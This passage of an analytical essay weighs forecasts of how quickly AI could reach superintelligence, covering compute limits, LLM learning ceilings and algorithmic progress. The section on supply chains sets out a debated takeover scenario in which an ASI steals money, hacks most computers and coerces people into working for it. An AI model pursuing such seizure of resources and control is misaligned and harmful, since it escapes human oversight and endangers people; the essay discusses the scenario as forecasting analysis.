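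The compute bottleneck is a serious objection to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. It mostly doesn't apply to Byrnes's argument, because he expects training a human-level AI to need so little computing power that a small team could run many full-scale experiments at once. The objection would count against him only if brain-like AGI needs more computing power than he thinks.

### Thorstad's doubts about accelerating growth

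The philosopher David Thorstad questions the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim is extraordinary and that its defenders, including Bostrom, have not supported it well enough. Ideas usually get harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A process can also go no faster than its slowest essential part. And in many fields, performance has improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

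A defender can accept all of this and still expect an intelligence explosion. The model used by Chan and colleagues accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but progress in it can still accelerate because better software enlarges the research workforce, whereas better chips never added chip designers. Linear gains are also compatible with reaching ASI, since Greenblatt's estimates of progress through the human range assume them.

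Thorstad's critique therefore weakens the prediction of endless acceleration more than the prediction of ASI, which requires only limited improvement. It also does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which doesn't rely on self-improvement. But Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. Without good evidence that σ and r are high enough, there is no strong reason to expect AI researchers to cross a large gap in a year.

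### Knowledge that AI has to get from the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products are separate steps, and each limits how fast change can happen. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

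Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much useful knowledge isn't in any text an AI could read. Some of it exists only in organisations' unwritten habits, and some won't exist until somebody runs the trial that produces it. Such trials are far more expensive and dangerous than practice games of Go, so nobody can test millions of drugs on patients or let a car learn from millions of crashes.

They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They don't see intelligence as a single scale on which AI climbs past people. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people gained power mainly through technology, with brains much like those of their Stone Age ancestors, and they expect AI to add to human power in the same way. They think the limits of the human brain leave AI much room to do better in only a few real tasks.

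If they are right about that, there is no level of superintelligence for research to reach. However, this debate defines ASI as AI that thinks better and faster than humans in nearly every field, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed matters in only a few areas, but research may be one of them.

Most of their argument about adoption concerns how quickly AI changes the world, rather than how soon ASI is built. Companies could build ASI in a laboratory while hospitals were still deciding whether to use an earlier model. The argument about missing knowledge applies to both, since ASI itself would take longer to build if an AI needed years of practice to become good at running companies or doing science.

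### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes thinks this treats AGI too much like earlier machines, because AGI would learn new occupations the way people do. *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the arrival of AGI to a growing population. When more people are born or immigrate, demand and production both rise, and most goods eventually get cheaper. Byrnes asks economists to explain how that works and then replace the word "humans" with "AGIs".

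A commenter on *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber* objected that doing anything new in the physical world involves many small difficulties, which people learn to overcome only by doing the work. Byrnes answered that he defines AGI as a system that can learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. The commenter withdrew the objection, saying they had confused AGI with today's AI.

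AGI could learn such work by definition, but the definition doesn't determine how long the work takes. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for concrete to set and for patients to recover. Many copies could practise at once and pool what they learn, which would help with skills like driving but much less with a ten-year trial. Byrnes's answer is therefore a strong reply to the idea that every industry needs its own AI development project, but a weaker reply to the argument that physical and biological processes will cause delays.

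Another commenter raised the issue of chip and electricity supply. Byrnes replied that AGI needs no rare materials in principle, since brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, and that open land for solar panels is plentiful. He also argued that if a profitable product depends on a scarce component, somebody will redesign it. The commenter agreed that such problems are solvable but noted that the slowest input limits the overall pace, and that switching to a different kind of computing would probably take many sequential steps. Byrnes accepts that growth won't be instant, though he expects it to be far faster than anything in economic history.

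In line with the commenter's point, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that once AGI can do all economically valuable work, growth in computing power drives economic growth. The economy could then change only about as fast as people and machines can build and power new chips. This finding concerns the economy after AGI exists and has little bearing on how long AGI takes to invent.

### Would ASI need human supply chains?

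A long exchange under *Foom & Doom 1* was about how long an ASI, once it existed, would still depend on people. A commenter argued that it could not take over quickly, because its chips and robots would come from long supply chains that only a working civilisation can maintain. The commenter also argued that developing technology to replace these supply chains, such as machines that assemble things atom by atom, would take at least a year of real experiments.

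Byrnes replied that the ASI could use human industry in the meantime. He thinks that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers, and get people to work for it by hiring, persuading or threatening them. He compared this to Stalin, who gained control of a country using ordinary human intelligence. The commenter answered that Stalin took years, that he already held a powerful office, and that other people kept the country's industry running.

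The commenter expected that without people, equipment would fail within weeks or months, and thought an AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to be able to keep producing robots. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that everyone dies, leaving one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last about 30 years and chips can last decades, so the AI could collect more of both from houses and data centres and run a copy of itself on each chip it found.

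The AI would eventually have to make new chips. Byrnes suggested that it could use electron-beam lithography machines, which draw very fine circuits and are much easier to build than the most advanced chip-making machines. They are too slow for human companies to use at scale, but the AI could fill enormous warehouses with millions of them. When the commenter objected that the power grid would collapse within days, Byrnes replied that his AI did not use the grid. The commenter had missed this, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly".

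They eventually agreed that the AI could survive, but not on how many years the rebuilding would take. Byrnes's case also depends on AI being very efficient. A solar panel and two robots would not keep a human-level copy running if it required a large data centre instead of a single chip.

Another commenter thought that an ASI without such exotic technology would first need robot mines and factories, so it would need people's help until it had automated the economy. That could take years, but the commenter expected people to help willingly in return for wealth, leisure and better medicine.

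## Whether superintelligence needs something other than LLMs

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years applies to a method that doesn't exist yet. If LLMs become superintelligent first, it will hardly matter whether the estimate was right. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that they never will, whatever further training or tools developers add. He declines to argue the point there, saying that everyone will probably find out quite soon. He gave some of his reasons in two essays in 2026, by which time LLMs could do far more than when he made the claim.

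### The ceiling on imitation

An LLM learns mostly by predicting human text. It reads a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the word the writer chose more probable. If the model favored a better sentence than the writer's, it would score worse. This is why Byrnes expects LLMs to hit a ceiling where human knowledge ends.

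This ceiling is still high. No person has read more than a tiny fraction of what an LLM trains on, so a model that only combined what different people know could beat each of them at many tasks. But by Byrnes's account, it has no way to get beyond that combined knowledge. Someone who says "huh?" can then work out something nobody explained to her, and the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language had no grammatical language to copy.

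A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neural networks have done something similar. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave simulated agents goals in a shared environment, and the agents developed a basic language of abstract symbols with a vocabulary and syntax. When they couldn't send symbols, they pointed and guided one another instead. Byrnes replied that these models have almost nothing to do with LLMs, because the experiment involves no imitation.

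He is right about that, and the result supports his view of imitation. But it also suggests that the limit comes from how developers train LLMs, which they can change, rather than from neural networks themselves. The agents needed goals and a reason to cooperate, but no theory of the cortex. Their language was very simple, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder inventions.

### Learning from checked answers

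Developers have changed the training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model that has already learned from human text writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the words in the successful attempts, and the model tries again. Nobody has to know the solution in advance as long as a program can check it, so human knowledge doesn't obviously limit what a model can learn through RLVR. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought RLVR would probably lead to models solving kinds of problems that people can't. The rewards can come from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or from the economy and nature.

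Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, accepts that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) matters a lot, but says imitation matters far more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar point in 2016, when he compared learning from raw data to a cake, learning from worked examples to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies his comparison to today's LLMs.

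Part of Byrnes's case is that a model learns very little from each attempt. When it imitates text, every word provides a correction. In RLVR, it may write thousands of words and then find out only whether the answer passed. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit at most, when p is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Suppose an attempt is 10,000 words long and each word of human text conveys one bit. Word for word, imitation then provides at least 10,000 times as much information. Byrnes suggests a similar proportion. Even if RLVR used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

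Commenters replied that a small amount of information can matter more than a large amount. Which pastry a bakery is famous for is information, but knowing it doesn't help anyone reason, while a whole reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. Another commenter asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their training compute on something that contributed so little. Byrnes then reworded his heading to refer to information instead of capabilities. The correction was needed, and the corrected argument does little to show whether there is a ceiling, because that depends on what the small addition does.

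Experiments that compare models with and without RLVR are better evidence. Byrnes cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which the model without RLVR could generally solve the same problems if it had up to about a thousand tries. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, reported that long enough training led to solutions the original model never found. Byrnes doubts that these were really new, because getting each step right more often greatly raises the chance of solving a long problem. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, even though it could already get each step right some of the time before the training.

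This arithmetic can also weaken Byrnes's argument, because many new proofs consist of familiar steps in an order nobody had found. A model that only became more reliable could therefore still prove things no person has proved. Byrnes also cites a paper co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use the reasoning methods it already has, such as going back to an earlier step or questioning an assumption. Knowing when to use such methods is a large part of research. Byrnes warns that all these papers used older, open models, so their findings may not apply to the best LLMs of 2026.

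Byrnes's other evidence is that people can still read the reasoning LLMs write before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so if RLVR had completely remade these models, their written reasoning should have become gibberish. A commenter objected that a model could think in new ways and still write in plain language, as mathematicians do. Byrnes agreed that some novelty is possible, but said nothing on the scale of AlphaZero has happened. In 72-hour training runs, AlphaZero surpassed everything that chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. RLVR has not done that for LLMs in any field, he wrote, "at least not today".

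### Learning that lasts

Byrnes has a stronger argument about continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience while the system is in use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers freeze an LLM's weights before release, so it learns nothing from its conversations with users. It can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the text available to it at the time. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field mostly treats continual learning as a matter of managing this context. Byrnes thinks this view confuses keeping track of information with building new understanding. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a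 world expert.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, an essay from March 2026, Byrnes imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, that trains by watching another program learn an Atari game. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million rounds by changing its own weights. After training, the transformer would have to reproduce all that improvement with its own weights frozen. He thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it. By the same reasoning, he argues, an LLM can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data.

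In the comments, Byrnes proposed training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it won't be able to build on them. An LLM passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, so learning a whole new field may require more steps than the LLM has layers.

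A commenter answered that the model can write down what it has worked out, and its earliest layers can read these notes when it produces the next word. That removes the limit on the number of steps, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write notes it will understand. Byrnes replied that the notes only add to the textbook, which the model still has to make sense of from the beginning each time. Nobody has run the experiment. The commenter's answer seems to work for a new idea that a model can explain in a few sentences, but Byrnes's seems stronger for a new field with hundreds of connected ideas.

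The commenter also doubted that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because the mathematics and computer science that research uses are already in the training data. If so, LLMs with frozen weights could still do the research that leads to ASI, and Byrnes's argument would be correct but irrelevant.

Byrnes's argument also doesn't apply to an LLM whose weights keep changing. A company could let a model work for a day, train it overnight on the best of what it wrote, and repeat this indefinitely. Byrnes accepts that such a loop would count as continual learning. He believes it won't get far with LLMs, but he doesn't argue for this and is content to wait and see. His essay makes a good case that imitation alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the missing piece must be a new kind of AI.

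People in the industry disagree about how hard it is to add continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying there is some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues still described continual learning as the next question for the field.

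### Byrnes's claims in late 2026

*Foom & Doom 1* makes two checkable claims. One is Byrnes's claim that LLMs will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. As of October 2026, no AI is known to have done so. The test is very demanding, and a commenter pointed out that most people couldn't pass it either and rely on a manager to assign their tasks and keep the project on track. LLMs could change the economy a great deal and still fail it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks that LLMs have had little economic effect outside programming because they lack necessary abilities, not because companies are slow to adopt them. He still expects AGI within a decade or two.

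Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools. This looks doubtful now that Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, though that is Anthropic's own measurement. An independent test fits his expectation better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models.

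ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the ability that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. It puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best LLM scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation published two scores it had verified for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% in a set-up with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

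Within six months of the March scores, LLMs had shown that they can work out unfamiliar rules. The difference between the two set-ups is also a problem for Byrnes's argument, because it came from using the context window better, without changing the model's weights. In tasks of this size, models seem able to use context for much of what he says requires learning. He can reply that a person can pick up one of these games in a single sitting, and his essay allows that context can stand in for a small amount of learning. But his argument is then about learning that takes months or years, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. Verifying a score also doesn't reveal how a model became good at the test, and companies may have trained on similar games after the test became public.

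Results on open mathematical problems raise a similar question. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including work on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many come with proofs in Lean, which anyone can check by computer, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. People have to check the others themselves, and OpenAI says that those could contain errors. A day after the release, it was too early to say how many would prove correct.

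Byrnes had commented on earlier results of this kind, mainly one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. He said that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand the solution through concepts they already know. He thought this was a bit like learning someone's name, and nothing like the years a teenager needs to master advanced number theory. His description seems fair, but it also fits most papers that people write. LLMs can evidently contribute new results, and it is still unclear how far anyone can get by recombining existing concepts.

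Byrnes has not settled on a clearer test. In 2026 he described the missing ability as a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, and said it was tricky to turn this into predictions about what LLMs will do. He was confident that LLMs would never invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours, but nobody could check that prediction until very late in the development of AI.

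### Attempts at other methods

In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large LLM. It has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, a design based on the brain. It learned from about a thousand puzzles and no human text. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1, an older collection of visual puzzles, and confirmed a score of 32%, which was high for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%.

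ARC Prize then tested which parts of the model produced its score, and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The two-part design modelled on the brain contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Much of the improvement came from a loop in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer. The model also depended heavily on training with the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and gained much less from training on other puzzles.

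This somewhat supports the idea that a small team can get surprising results with very little computing power. It also suggests that a new method's first impressive result may come from a training technique that LLM developers can copy. The model attracted wide attention within weeks, even though it was good at only a few kinds of puzzle. Researchers clearly do notice small models that do well on a test that LLMs do poorly on, which counts against Byrnes's expectation that the next kind of AI will stay obscure until shortly before ASI.

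Several researchers have started companies to develop other approaches. LeCun, who calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to build models that learn to predict how the world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has said little about its methods. The strongest general systems in October 2026 are still LLMs. If one of these companies finds a better method, a well-funded team will be working on it from the start, which is closer to what Greenblatt expects than to the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

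### How soon a replacement might come

Even people who are sure that LLMs will fall short can't assume that AGI is far away, according to Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last big advance came a years ago, the chance that the next one is still more than t years away is

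P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

When he wrote, transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was sixteen by his count. The formula then gives these waiting times, in years from 2026.

| Size of the advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| As big as deep learning | 5 | 16 | 48 |

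Alexander emphasises the 25% chance of an advance within three to five years, which is about when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI. He thinks the waits will probably be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI will soon help them. But the same rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, or 48 for the larger advance. It also applies to the next advance of a given size, which may not be the one AGI requires. The argument is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is distant, but it gives almost no support to any particular date.

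Alexander expects companies to stay with LLMs as long as more computing power keeps improving them. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about, and then progress at the same rate from where LLMs left off. If he is right, the new method will still need as much research to reach superintelligence as LLMs would have needed, and Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years will be far too low.

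He gives little reason why the rate should stay the same, and one of his own points suggests it might not. He notes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that companies could now give a new method enough computing power for a model the size of the human brain almost at once. A method that skipped those years could improve much faster than LLMs did. Past changes of method seem to have kept a trend going, but they were mostly improvements that developers could fit into existing systems, and Byrnes predicts a method that is less compatible with those systems.

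### A new method joined to LLMs

Many people expect something in between, in which developers add the missing ability to an LLM. Some think small changes, such as regularly retraining a model on its own best reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. Such a system would begin with nearly everything people have written, so it could outdo today's LLMs, and start Byrnes's count, while it was still rather bad at learning from experience.

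Suppose the first version needs 1,000 examples to learn what a person learns from ten. Its developers would have to make its learning 100 times as efficient to match people. This would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled every year, one of the rates Greenblatt considered for a new method, and two years if it rose tenfold every year. A company with 500 researchers on the problem would spend between 1,000 and 2,100 person-years. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a gap could be far larger than 30 person-years and far smaller than the 200,000 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

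The research gap could also be very small if lasting learning is the only thing LLMs lack and the first LLM to have it already learns as well as a person. Takeoff might then be as sudden as Byrnes expects, but it would happen inside a large AI company, with a descendant of the LLMs that people already use.

LLMs might instead discover the new method themselves, which would bring ASI sooner without changing the gap Byrnes describes. The 30 person-years of work after the discovery would hardly slow a company with thousands of AI researchers. Its pace would depend on the training runs. If Byrnes is right that one run takes a couple of weeks, ten runs in a row would take less than five months.

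## Whether progress comes in a few insights or many small gains

A research gap of 30 person-years is plausible only if a few ideas account for most of the progress. A small team might find and combine a handful of ideas in a year or two, but it couldn't find and test thousands of small ones. Both sides use the history of LLMs to judge which pattern to expect, because LLMs are the best-documented case of a learning method improving.

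### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the computing power needed for a fixed result. If a certain score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes a third of that now, the algorithms have improved threefold. A threefold gain every year compounds to a 243-fold gain over five years. A training run that cost $100 million at the start would then cost about $410,000, even if chips got no cheaper.

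The figure of roughly three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Over five years, the gain could therefore be anywhere from sevenfold to a billionfold, so the estimate is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. It also covers only how well models predict text. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the method doesn't measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics.

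Other estimates are higher. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, puts it at 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and the estimate includes gains from training after the main run. A commenter objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models look very efficient by comparison. If so, the estimate is a better measure of how easily others can overtake an inefficient model than of how fast the best methods improve.

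None of these rates shows how many ideas produced the gain. A threefold improvement could come from one discovery or from twelve improvements of about 10% each.

### What made LLMs more efficient

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular changes. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. With all the newer versions in place, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (the older kind of network that transformers replaced), rather than the 21.7 times predicted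 by multiplying the separate gains.

That is far below the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some changes help more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, with at most 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a low level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one.

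A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) as compute C grows, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The new method then needs compute proportional to C^(a/b) to match the old one, so its advantage is

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.8, for example, every hundredfold increase in compute makes the advantage 2.5 times larger, without anyone improving the algorithm.

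Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, though the largest training runs of the time used far more. The other large gain came in 2022, when developers replaced Kaplan scaling, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, with Chinchilla scaling. The Kaplan rule had favoured models that were too large for their data. Because gains multiply, the last column uses logarithms to divide the total among them.

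| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, many small innovations, or an error in the extrapolation. The extrapolation is the weakest part because it extends results from very small models across several orders of magnitude. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the explained gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction.

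If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency gains came mostly from two ideas, which supports Byrnes's argument. But those ideas needed huge amounts of compute to produce large gains. In training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give. They also point out that an important idea may look modest when tested on a small machine. A basement team could therefore have the right idea and not recognise it, unless the idea works as well at small scale as Byrnes expects.

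The result is a more direct problem for a software intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large training runs. In its extreme case, better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast holds the compute for each training run fixed, so AI researchers in their scenario couldn't count on repeating gains that depended on larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* more cautiously says that such gains can support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

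### Byrnes's account of the long tail

Byrnes used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He divides progress since the transformer into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he puts at less than ten times since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify.
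- Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups. This might make a crude first version 20 times as fast, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including material written by paid experts and text generated by larger models.
- New abilities that don't fit a measure of efficiency, such as working with images, or learning from human feedback and from checked answers.

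He thinks the larger estimates mix these up. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold because models get bigger, Ho and colleagues' method counts that as algorithmic progress, even if nobody has improved the transformer. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If engineers then restore the lost speed, one could call that an algorithmic gain, but the company's growth in computing power already includes it.

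Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. Seven years later, nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100 times, or a little under twofold a year.

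Byrnes cares about this history because of an older debate over machine learning. The debate is about whether researchers quickly get close to the best result that their data and hardware allow, a view he associates with Christiano, or need thousands of person-years to find many improvements that together make a method many times more efficient. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's hardware, data and other software, could plausibly have nearly caught up with the machine learning of 2017 in three years. That would be 60 person-years, twice Byrnes's upper figure for the research gap. If Christiano's view also applied to brain-like AGI, it would help the case for a sudden takeoff, even though he is the best-known advocate of a gradual one.

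Byrnes thinks the case is even stronger for brain-like AGI. It wouldn't get its abilities from human text, so developers wouldn't have a long series of improvements to make to that text. It would also need so little computing power that its developers could test ideas much faster than LLM developers can.

His first point is reasonable if such an AI learns without much human data, though its developers might still spend a long time improving its learning environments. The second depends on his estimate of how much computing power it needs. Neither point covers his fifth category. Learning from human feedback and from checked answers made LLMs far more useful, and an efficiency figure leaves out the research it took to find those methods. The first brain-like AI might need similar additions before it became superintelligent.

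Small gains from past research also don't necessarily mean that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is small. If years of work by thousands of people made the core algorithm only ten times better, the method may have been nearly as good as it could get, or the remaining improvements may have been very hard to find. The small total supports Byrnes's argument only if brain-like AGI can become superintelligent without improvements of that kind, as he assumes it can.

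### Objections to the estimate

Byrnes says he has no experience of training LLMs, and he revised the post heavily within days in response to comments. He had originally estimated that improvements to the core algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, gave a gain of three to five times. He raised the estimate to ten times after a commenter listed more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, taken from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The commenter thought the field had produced over 40 innovations, and that one recent optimizer, Muon, was worth a factor of two by itself.

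The combined effect of forty innovations could be large or small, depending on how much each one saves and how much they overlap. If each saved 10% and they combined perfectly, they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 68. If each saved 5%, the factor would be about 8, and overlaps like those Gundlach and colleagues measured would reduce it further. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that recent gains are substantial. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which used more powerful chips. Epoch adds that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier ones.

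The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021 that used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. DeepMind's paper describes no technique that obviously explains this. The example suggests that companies have a lot of unpublished know-how. Byrnes replied that better data could explain the result just as well, since Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books. He also allowed that DeepMind might have had better-tuned settings or other secrets. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

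Another commenter argued that Byrnes draws the line between data and algorithms in the wrong place. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and a better algorithm produced those games. Better algorithms also produced much of the text that LLMs now generate to train other LLMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in AI software to include both better algorithms and better data, and calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. The objection matters for the research gap because methods by which an AI produces its own training experience might carry over to an AI that doesn't use human writing, while gains from human writing wouldn't.

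Another criticism is that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments may be too small to detect improvements that appear only in large models. Byrnes accepted that their accounting probably contains minor errors, and the commenter replied that the errors could be large. The criticism seems right, because a study that finds scale effects can't easily rule out more of them beyond the range it tested. The study is still good evidence that a few large changes can look like a steady yearly rate of progress, but it is weaker evidence against a long tail of small gains, especially after 2023, when the study ends.

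### One missing idea or several known factors

People often seem to learn from far less experience than machines do. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens. If one undiscovered idea explains the difference, finding it could bring a sudden improvement. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that several familiar factors explain most of the difference.

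Prior knowledge matters most. The teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of roads, objects and other people. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Finishing the game then took players more than 20 minutes, up from less than two. The post also estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open collections of training text contain.

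Another factor is that some programs learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2 does this, and after the equivalent of two hours of play it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly at some games that need long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. The post adds that the brain is probably much larger than any LLM, and larger networks need fewer examples. Most of these factors reduce the experience a machine needs by using more computing power.

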